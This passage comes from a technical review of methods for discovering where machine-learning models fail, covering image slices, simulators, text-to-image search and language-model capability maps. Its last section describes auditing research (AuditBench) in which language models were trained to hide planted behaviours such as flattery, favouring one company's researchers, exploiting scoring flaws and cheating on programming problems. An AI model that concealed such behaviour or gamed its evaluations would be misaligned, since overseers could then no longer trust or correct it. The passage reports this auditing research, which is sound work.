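$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y\big)$$

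where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ measures how far $P$ is from $Q$.

Suppose a bird classifier gives "lake" a probability of 0.8 and the class "waterbird" a probability of 0.7. Setting "lake" to 0 lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.2, and setting it to 1 raises it to 0.8. The two divergences are

$$0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.3} = 0.534 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} = 0.026$$

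so the score for "lake" is

$$0.2 \times 0.534 + 0.8 \times 0.026 \approx 0.13$$

In the experiments, the label predictor received each concept rounded to 0 or 1. Because "lake" is rounded to 1, the second term is zero and the original probability of "waterbird" is 0.8. The score becomes 0.2 × 0.832, or about 0.17. If the encoder had assigned "lake" a probability of 0.99, the score would be 0.01 × 0.832, or about 0.008. A concept that the encoder predicts wrongly with high confidence can therefore rank low even when it caused the error.

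For each true class, the program averages the scores over the misclassified images and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts. It then clusters the misclassified images by the log-odds of those concepts, $\ln\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}$, using a Gaussian mixture model like Domino's. Two more terms encourage the members of a cluster to share both true and predicted concept values. For example, one cluster might contain small birds that the encoder predicts are medium-sized.

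To choose keywords, CB-SLICE repeats the intervention but measures the change in an image's slice membership instead of the change in its class. It uses the concepts with the largest average effect as keywords, and reports each one's predicted value and whether that value was correct.

In one slice, the model labelled landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. In another experiment, a model had to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of the training images with two 1s were red. When the digits weren't red, the model recognised both 1s but gave the wrong sum.

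The fault in the digit example was in the label predictor, which contradicts the paper's premise that systematic errors must come from the concept predictions. But the example also shows a strength of the method, which can identify which half of the model to repair. A keyword doesn't prove that its concept caused the errors, because a concept can determine which slice an image joins without affecting its class. The developer can test a mispredicted keyword by setting the concept to its true value and checking whether the output becomes correct.

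### Results against the baselines

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error slices. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so the error slices are the exceptions. MetaShift similarly links cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones. For concept-bottleneck models with both parts trained together, Precision@10 was:

| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
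|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Digit sums | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage because it clusters only misclassified images. On Waterbirds, the two known slices make up about 5% of the validation images but about 48% of the errors, based on the published accuracies. Ten images chosen at random from the whole set would have an average precision of about 0.03 across the two slices, compared with about 0.24 for ten random errors. Konforti and colleagues themselves suggest that working only with errors explains part of the advantage.

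The comparison also changed HiBug2 by giving it the true concept labels instead of GPT's tags. This should help, but HiBug2 searched all classes together, so a slice such as "on water" contains far more waterbirds than misclassified landbirds. Domino's scores also depend on the setup. Domino had only four clusters on Waterbirds, compared with ten for CB-SLICE. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a different version of the task, Domino scored 1.00 and LADDER, another language-driven method, scored 0.86.

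CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so it also leaves out the information needed to calculate an error gap. Its keywords may describe many images that the model gets right. For example, the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water.

### Where the concepts stop

CB-SLICE explains a concept-bottleneck model, so it resolves the objection only for developers who use one. Training such a model as a stand-in for an ordinary network can mislead, because the two fail differently. On women without lipstick in CelebA, the ordinary network was 95% accurate and the jointly trained concept model was 71% accurate. On cats outdoors, the figures were 68% and 38%. Some of the failures that CB-SLICE finds may therefore come from the bottleneck.

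Konforti and colleagues point out that developers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network and newer designs have narrowed the performance gap. The concept-based abductive explanations described earlier need no retraining, but they depend on CLIP to locate the concepts.

The concept labels can also come from an external model. For MetaShift, CLIP labeled the concepts in each image, so its mistakes became part of the training data.

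Even accurate labels cover only the concepts on the list. If a model that detects collapsed lungs relies on chest drains but "chest drain" isn't a listed concept, the keywords can't include it. The drain can still affect the output, because the encoder may use it as evidence for a listed concept. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, so this use wouldn't be visible in the way the label predictor's reasoning is.

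This leaves the landbird example unresolved. Konforti and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the wrong size prediction and argue that the background alone doesn't explain it. But the encoder may have predicted "medium size" partly because the bird was on a lake, in which case the background was still a cause. To find out, a developer would have to replace the lake with a forest, leave the bird unchanged, and see whether the predicted size changes.

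## Generating new inputs to find where models fail

Existing photographs can't easily show whether the lake made the landbird look medium-sized, because none shows the same bird in front of a forest. More generally, a fixed test set can't show which of two attributes causes the errors if they always occur together. It also misses failures in regions where it has no examples.

Suppose a face classifier is wrong about 20% of people with short hair and 5% of people with long hair, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned people and 20% of the light-skinned people in the test set have short hair, the classifier is wrong about 17% of the dark-skinned people and 8% of the light-skinned people. This looks like bias by skin colour, although changing only the skin colour in a photograph would make no difference. A tester who knows each person's hair length can compare people with similar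 hair, but not if everyone in one group has short hair and everyone in the other has long hair.

Generated inputs let a tester change one attribute and hold the others constant. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) compared this method with testing on existing photographs. For gender classifiers, the existing photographs suggested bias by gender and skin colour, whereas the synthetic faces showed effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

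### Varying one factor in a driving simulator

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) apply controlled variation to programs that drive a simulated car. In one series of scenes, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The simulated car is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues count any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked, to leave room for mirrors and a safety margin.

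At each width $x$, they estimate the probability that the program attempts the gap and the probability that it gets through without contact. Where the results are mixed, they fit a curve to each:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and $x^*$ is the boundary, the width at which the probability is one half. With three runs per width, the results included:

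| Program | Attempts from | Passes cleanly from | Stops at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

The usual driving score hides these differences because it gives more points for progress along the route. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo pushed through and averaged 52.2 points, while the programs that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

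A boundary found this way applies only to the scene that produced it. When street barriers and a vending machine formed the gap, SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any program, and HiP-AD needed the most room. In another series that varied only the type of roadside object, TFv6 passed 12 types every time but stopped in two of three runs each for a vending machine and a plastic chair. "Gap narrower than 2.84 metres" therefore does not fully describe where TFv6 fails.

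The boundaries are also uncertain. Repeating one scene with identical settings produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, because the simulated physics diverged after a collision. The width at which TFv6 starts to attempt the gap has a 95% interval of 2.59 to 3.06 metres.

### FailureAtlas and the smallest failing combination

A text-to-image model accepts any description, so varying one factor at a time covers very little of its input space. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailureAtlas, which searches combinations of factors. It starts with a combination and generates images to test it, whereas HiBug2, whose three creators also worked on FailureAtlas, searches the tags of existing images.

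The program's vocabulary has 758 entities, such as "clock", and 437 attributes, such as "wooden". A language model marks which pairs make sense. The program tests each entity alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generates 25 images for each combination, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. The combination fails if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt.

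When a combination fails, FailureAtlas skips every longer combination that contains it. If "wooden table" fails, for example, the program never tests "small wooden table". For each failure it reports, the shorter combinations inside it have therefore passed. Flux.1-dev, one of the newer models Chen and colleagues examined, often failed to draw a grey camera but consistently drew cameras in other colours. The problem must therefore lie in the colour grey or its pairing with cameras, and testing grey on other objects would show which.

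The pruning assumes that adding an attribute never makes a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. For example, "a red strawberry" can be less ambiguous than "a strawberry". The model might therefore succeed on some of the skipped combinations.

They ran the full search on two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo:

| Prompt | SD 1.5 tested | SD 1.5 failed | SDXL tested | SDXL failed |
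|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo has more failures in total because more of its short combinations passed, which left more long ones to test. The first row is a fairer comparison because both models were tested on the same prompts.

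Pruning reduced the two-attribute combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 4.2% of those possible, but the search still required about 11 million images. To find failures sooner, FailureAtlas trains a small network on the results so far and starts with the combinations it predicts are most likely to fail. Among two-attribute prompts, it found 10,000 failures in about 12,500 tests. At the overall failure rate of 44%, testing in random order would have taken about 22,700.

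Errors by the automatic judge may account for some of the failures. The judge agreed with people on 96% of entities but only about 85% of attributes. If it were equally unreliable on flawless images, a perfect model would score about 85% on attributes, only about five points above the 80% cutoff. This could partly explain why the failure rate jumps when the first attribute is added. Chance can also cause failures near the cutoff. A model that draws an object correctly 85% of the time would fail a 25-image test about one time in six.

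Chen and colleagues then compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a random sample of one million items from its training data. On average, the entities and attributes that the model drew poorly appeared less often in the sample. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to scarce data if the entity or attribute's frequency is below a chosen fraction of the average. But a few very common objects can raise the average so much that most objects fall below it, whether or not the model fails on them. Rare objects may also be harder to draw or to judge. Chen and colleagues describe the link as an indication, and note that the model also failed on some fairly common entities, such as "badminton". Retraining with more images of the rare objects would be a stronger test of whether scarce data causes the failures.

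### Rules for failures in slow simulations

Some systems take minutes per test, so running millions of tests is impractical. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, work with a limited number of runs. They tested conventional control software, including an aircraft autopilot and a program that manages network traffic, but their method needs only inputs and outcomes, so it would also work for learned models.

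Each simulation run gets a score, which is negative if the system breaks its requirement. After some initial runs, the program trains a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the score of a new test. The program then adds and subtracts the surrogate's average error to get a range around the prediction. If the prediction is 8 and the average error is 2, the range is 6 to 10. Every score in that range is a pass, so the program records a pass without running the simulation. If the prediction is −1, the range is −3 to 1, which includes both passes and failures, so the program runs the simulation and retrains the surrogate on the result. The program trains seven types of surrogate and always uses the one with the lowest error.

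Individual errors can exceed the average, so some recorded outcomes are wrong. On 12 problems that were quick enough to check, about 1.4% of the outcomes were wrong. A rule learner then turns all the outcomes into a failure model, a list of conditions under which the system fails.

Jodat and colleagues tested these rules on new random inputs for 16 problems. The rules predicted the outcome correctly 83% of the time. Of the inputs they predicted would fail, 72% did (the failing region's purity), and they predicted 88% of all failures (its coverage). Rules learned from random tests had a purity of 57% and a coverage of 83%.

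Many failures in a simulator are spurious, meaning the test broke an assumption about how people would use the system. For example, one rule predicted that the autopilot would fail to reach its target altitude if the pilot kept the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds, but no autopilot could climb under those conditions.

Jodat and colleagues looked for such cases by selecting rules with 100% confidence, meaning every recorded test that matched the rule had failed. A network expert confirmed that all seven of these rules for the traffic program described overload. One of them set a combined limit on three high-priority types of traffic, which he said he couldn't have worked out from experience. Of the 56 rules for the autopilot, 47 were confirmed as spurious by checking them against the aircraft's handbook. The other nine may describe real faults.

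The 83% accuracy therefore measures how well the rules predict failure, not how well they separate real failures from spurious ones. Constant failure doesn't show that an input is invalid. For example, the original temperature alarm fails at every reading from 40 up to 50 degrees, which is a real fault. The rules do make it easier for an expert to separate the two, because the expert can judge a few conditions instead of thousands of tests.

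### AdaVision's search with a person

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, involve a person throughout the search. A user of their tool, AdaVision, types a topic such as "stop sign". CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, and the tool runs the tested model on them. The user marks some results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the topic with the embeddings of up to three marked images, preferably failures, so it returns more pictures like them. The user can then narrow the topic, perhaps to "stop sign in snow". The language model GPT-3 also suggests new topics based on those that have produced failures.

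Gao and colleagues say an image generator could replace the collection of photographs. Retrieved photographs avoid the flaws of synthetic ones, but the user can't change only the snow in them.

Forty people with training in machine learning each tested a model in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes. One round used the full tool. The other offered only a search by topic name, without adaptive results, automatic labels or suggested topics. People found almost twice as many failures with the full tool. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations for image classification, 0.88 for object detection and 0.97 for captioning. Twelve people found at least two distinct problems when using the full tool, compared with one person when using the basic search. Participants also rated the task as less difficult with the full tool, at 3.05 out of 5 compared with 4.10.

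The study switched off all three features together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Finding more failures is also partly a result of the design, because the tool looks for images similar to earlier failures. Gao and colleagues therefore took the topics people had found for six kinds of object, added some from their own sessions, and tested them on new images retrieved by topic name alone. The failure rates for two classifiers were:

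| Topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The users had tested only ViT-H/14, so the high rate for ResNet-50 suggests that many of these images are hard for classifiers in general. The comparison excludes Domino's nonsensical or irrelevant captions, which made up 62% of one set and 33% of the other. AdaVision's topics contain many more failures, but ViT-H/14 was still right on more than 70% of the images that matched them.

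### Faults in the generator

If a generator draws an orange when the prompt asks for a lemon, a classifier that answers "orange" is correct, but the test records an error. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) used generated images to find descriptions that caused unusually many errors, then confirmed that the failures also occurred with other generators and with real photographs from Google Image Search. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) instead collected 555,000 human judgements of its synthetic faces, including whether pairs of images showed the same person.

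Simulated scenes need physical checks too. Bulat and colleagues considered placing 23 objects beside the road and rejected seven that passed every geometric check but tipped, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. They also measured whether each gap was passable instead of relying on the expert program, which hit one vending machine in all 36 runs although there was always room to pass. For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches over object positions, lighting and camera angles, and repairs scenes that no longer have the arrangement the task requires.

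Some robotics researchers replace the simulator with a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a generated video showed a robot touching a person's hand after the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" The team reproduced the unsafe examples with real props, which confirms those failures but doesn't show how many others the video model missed.

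In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator to look for missed failures. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes with sharply different robot success rates. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the world models understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the robot's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Rerunning the simulator reproduced the differences almost exactly, so random variation doesn't explain the errors. A tester who relied on these world models could therefore miss the edge of a failing region.

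### How often the failures would occur

A search for failures will find them more often than users do, but it can find the same one repeatedly. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, removes near-duplicate failures and groups the rest by the sequence of events that led to them. Jodat and colleagues likewise warn that counting individual failures would have greatly exaggerated the advantage of their method.

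If the tester knows how likely each input is in use, $p(x)$, and in the search, $q(x)$, importance sampling can correct the failure rate:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,x_i \text{ fails}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose 1% of a car's journeys are on ice, but 50 of its 100 tests are. The car fails 20 of the icy tests and none of the others, so its raw failure rate is 20%. Each icy test gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate in use is therefore 20 × 0.02/100, or 0.4%.

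The correction works only if the search can reach every kind of failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found recurring patterns of failure in a commercial driving system that caused collisions again in similar scenarios. But it leaves overfitting and mode collapse to future work. In mode collapse, a search keeps returning the same few failures, so an estimate based on it would omit the rest.

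For an image generator, the weights would have to come from a record of what people ask it to draw. FailureAtlas has no such record, so it counts "dusty chopstick" and "person bending down" equally in its totals.

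## Failing regions in language models

A language model takes any text as input and returns text, so its failing regions are harder to define than those of the models described so far. Prompts have no fixed attributes to serve as columns, and their topics may have little to do with their difficulty. For example, a question about trains may require the same mathematics as one about rainfall, but quite different mathematics from another question about trains. Users also give one model very different tasks, which have to be checked in different ways. A program can check a sum, but judging whether a summary is faithful requires reading it, and researchers usually use a second language model for that.

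Researchers define most regions by a description, such as "questions that require trigonometry", and a language model decides which prompts fit. Mistakes in this sorting put the wrong prompts in the region, and mistakes by the judge distort the region's error gap.

### Learning a slice from a few labels

Classification needs no judge, because the output is one of a few labels. Suppose a moderator notices that a model has misjudged several online comments that seem alike. To find the others, she could read every comment and mark whether it belongs with them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work with active learning. A program trains a classifier on a few of her marks, shows her the comment whose membership is least certain, and retrains after she marks it. If the classifier gives three comments probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and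 0.10 of belonging, the program shows her the second.

They tested this on Jigsaw, a public dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, whose existing labels took the moderator's place. They represented each comment in two ways. One was its embedding from the second-to-last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding $z$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_k$. A common version chooses the weights $a_k$ and the directions to minimise

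$$\Big\lVert z - \sum_k a_k d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |a_k|$$

The first term keeps the sum close to the original embedding, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. Because only a few directions are active for any one comment, each direction often matches something people can recognise, such as a mention of religion.

The best results for a slice based on the reader reaction "disagree" were:

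| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 (2%) |
| Embedding | Linear SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 (28%) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 (12%) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 (8%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 2 to 10% of the membership labels can be enough for competitive accuracy. Requesting labels for comments whose membership was uncertain worked better than choosing comments at random or deliberately varying the selection. The sparse features helped the simple classifier and made training steadier, but a neural network using the ordinary embedding gave the best result, though it needed careful tuning. Slices whose members share vocabulary, such as "female" and "christian", needed only a few hundred labels, while some slices based on reactions hardly improved with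 fewer than 1,000.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each slice is. If 80% of comments fall outside a slice, a classifier that always predicts "no" is 80% accurate. Each figure is also the highest accuracy a method reached on the test data, so luck tends to inflate it. The slices came from the dataset's annotations, with no error rate reported for any of them, so the experiment shows how easily a program can learn to recognise a slice but not whether the model fails on it. The experiment also covers only classification, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for open-ended answers.

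### A tree of capabilities

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark with a score for every question. A language model writes a short description of the capability each question tests, leaving out the question's specific content. EvalTree embeds these descriptions and clusters them recursively into a tree, with one question at each leaf. Working upward from the leaves, a language model then summarises the descriptions below each node.

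EvalTree then looks for nodes where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold $\tau$. If the model solves $c$ of a node's $n$ questions, a binomial test computes the probability that a model with a true accuracy of $\tau$ would solve so few:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\tau^k(1-\tau)^{n-k}$$

For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with exactly that accuracy has a 0.003 probability of solving 20 or fewer of 50 questions, so solving only 20 is strong evidence of a weakness. Solving 4 of 10 is the same accuracy, but the probability of solving 4 or fewer is 0.17, so that node doesn't pass the test for a weakness.

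EvalTree reports a node only if all of its sufficiently large children also pass the test. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, it doesn't report "algebra" but moves down the tree and may report "abstract algebra". Slice Finder, by contrast, stops at the first bad slice.

On a benchmark of competition mathematics, EvalTree found that GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% accurate at geometry that required trigonometry. On held-out questions, accuracy was lower on the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those from two earlier methods. One used a language model to describe differences between solved and unsolved questions, and the other used one to sort questions into a single layer of categories. Finding 20 weaknesses cost about 20 times as much with the first method and 8 times as much with the second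 as with EvalTree. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for testing many nodes, and suggest adjusting the threshold instead. Checking the results on held-out questions protects better against weaknesses that appear by chance, and accuracy on the reported weaknesses generally stayed below the threshold there.

A weak node can also reveal a fault in the judge. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' replies. EvalTree found a node about ethical and inclusive communication where GPT-4 ranked well below Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model. Many prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to ones that refused. GPT-4's low rank reflected this preference, so a developer who tried to fix it would have made the model's behavior worse.

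### Skills across benchmarks

A tree puts each question on only one branch, even though solving it may take several skills. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) instead groups questions from 12 benchmarks into skill slices. Each slice contains all the questions that use a given skill, whichever benchmark they come from, so a question can belong to many slices. GPT-4o identified the skills by writing a step-by-step solution to each of the 46,000 questions and naming the skill used in each step at several levels of detail, from "perception" to "treble clef recognition".

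This produced 128,000 different skill names, but only 278 slices with at least 100 questions. Merging names with nearly identical meanings raised the number of such slices to 332. To check the labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed the listed skills with random unrelated ones and had three other models mark which were relevant. The models accepted 94.1% of the skills GPT-4o had listed, and people accepted 95.7% of a smaller sample. The rate was about the same for questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so a model can name the skills a question needs without being able to answer it.

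Three leading models of 2024 had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Some of the largest differences could be due to chance. If two models each answered 60% of questions correctly and independently, their scores would differ by 14 points or more on about one in 20 slices of 100 questions, or roughly 16 of 332. Models often miss the same questions, though, which makes large chance differences rarer.

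The overall pattern has better support. Nearly all of Gemini's largest relative weaknesses concerned law, which wouldn't happen if they were random. Moayeri and colleagues also sent each question to the model with the best record on the relevant skills across the other questions. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% over using any one of the three models for every question.

### Searching an encyclopedia for missing knowledge

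Benchmarks cover only a small part of what a model might be asked about. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for gaps in a model's knowledge, using a fixed budget of questions. Their algorithm, stochastic error ascent (SEA), starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, with rephrasings so that one awkward wording doesn't decide the result. If the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's 25 questions wrong, SEA marks the paragraph as a source. It then finds the paragraphs most similar to its sources, picks 40 at random and repeats the process.

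A source can lead the search towards easy material, so SEA scores each one by the average error rate of all the paragraphs it led to:

$$\pi(p) = \frac{1}{|D(p)|}\sum_{v \in D(p)} T_v$$

Here $D(p)$ is the set of paragraphs that the search reached from $p$, directly or through other sources, and $T_v$ is the error rate on paragraph $v$. A source that led to paragraphs with error rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.7 and stays. If the error rates were 0.4 and 0.2, the source would score 0.3, and SEA would drop it for falling below the cutoff of 0.5.

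Across eight models, the average error rate was 38% on SEA's questions and 30% on an equal number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier program. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 42% and 26%. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead of using SEA's search, the error rate barely rose from one step to the next. This is good evidence that gaps in knowledge cluster by meaning, as image errors do in embeddings. Writing 20,000 questions cost about $30 per model, and answering them cost from $0.35 to $48.

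The paper also claims to find 40.7 times as many errors as the program Automated Capability Discovery, but this compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks, which are different units. Five students checked 1,000 questions and confirmed that every answer was correct according to its paragraph. This doesn't establish that every question was clear to someone who hadn't seen the paragraph.

SEA also covers only about 0.003% of the collection, or 800 paragraphs (20 steps of 40 paragraphs each). The search finds areas where a model knows little, but it can't show how much of Wikipedia the model doesn't know, or that the model does well in the areas the search never visited.

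### From one model generation to the next

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so a map is more useful if its regions persist. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, examined successive GPT and Mistral models with a program that generates questions and checks the answers with web searches and code. To choose which earlier question $v$ to build on, it adds a bonus for neglected questions to the failure rate so far:

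$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

$N(v)$ is the number of new questions generated from $v$, $E(v)$ is how many of them the model failed, and $N(u)$ is the number generated from the question above $v$ in the search tree. Suppose $N(u)$ is 20, and one candidate has led to 9 failures in 15 attempts and another to 2 in 5. The program continues with the first candidate if $\beta = 0.5$, since their scores are then 0.82 and 0.79, but switches to the second if $\beta = 1$, which changes the scores to 1.05 and 1.17.

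ProbeLLM clusters a tested model's failures by both the question and a description of the mistake. For each cluster, it then gives a language model typical failures, failures near the cluster's edge, and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The contrast helps the language model describe where the failures stop. But between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the tested model, didn't fit any cluster.

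In both families, Huang and colleagues found that failures formed fewer, tighter clusters in newer models. Some clusters persisted across versions in a different form, while others appeared in narrow specialities such as hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics. However, the search generated different questions for each model, so a cluster could be missing from one model's map because the search had not tested that topic.

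*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions mainly by which models fail on them. For each of 18 models, Saban built the groups from the other 17 and then predicted where the remaining model was weak. Predictions based on the most similar model's record ranked a weak group as weaker than a strong one 88% of the time. Models therefore share some weaknesses, but the 17 often included a close relative of the model being predicted, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new generation of models. Saban acknowledges that similar predictions become less accurate for models stronger than those already tested. Twelve models also had no results on three of the six benchmarks. The program filled these gaps with each model's average, so some groups may partly reflect which results were missing.

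Weak and strong models seem to share broad kinds of failure. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that repeating steps, disregarding instructions and checking poorly were among the most common failures of both small and leading models on command-line tasks. In *CritICL* (2026), the ranking of failure types was similar for small and large models in the same family, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. But on the simulated workplace tasks in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning, whereas stronger ones mostly failed to infer what the context required.

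*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy while the new model fails on questions the old one answered correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses when models judged search results. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and its version 3.5 successor, the loss rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so it depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model.

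Some apparent changes may be noise, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one kind in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs, although their first-run scores were statistically compatible. When the researchers repeated two comparisons between model versions, only one of the differences held. An old map is therefore a reasonable guide to where to test a new model, but a developer has to measure the error gaps again, with several runs per question.

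### Audits of planted behaviour

A factually correct reply can still be undesirable, for example if it flatters the user or promotes a political cause. A model may behave this way only on certain inputs, so finding the behaviour also means finding a region. To test whether auditors can do this, researchers train a model to behave badly in a known way and have others look for the behaviour, much as they plant slices to test methods for images. In an early experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden tendency to exploit flaws in how it was scored.

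*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and extends the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The team trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two kinds of further training to make the model less likely to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, affect many replies, while others appear only under narrow conditions. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Anthropic employs several members of the AuditBench team.

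Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor, with 16 attempts for each model and set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess matched. It succeeded in only 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which generates many varied prompts and collects the model's responses.

The auditor rarely found contextual optimism through conversation. A tool that made the model write messages a user might send revealed the model's training examples, which featured people from Anthropic. With this clue to the region where the behavior appears, the auditor found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

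Prepared test scenarios covered different regions from free conversation. With their results, the auditor found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it found a model's bias towards animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60, because it relied on the scenarios and asked fewer questions of its own. The auditor also sometimes missed a problem despite having evidence of the right region. When a model cheated on impossible programming problems, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

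Success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained to show the behaviour and to hide it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop in ordinary training, so real audits may succeed less often.

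Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time, which sets a minimum purity for the region. The rate also had to exceed that of the unmodified Qwen3 14B by a clear margin. Only seven models passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama versions showed the behaviour more often than the original model did, but it could still be rare. An auditor may miss a rare behaviour because it never appeared in the responses they saw.

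### When a prompt looks like a test

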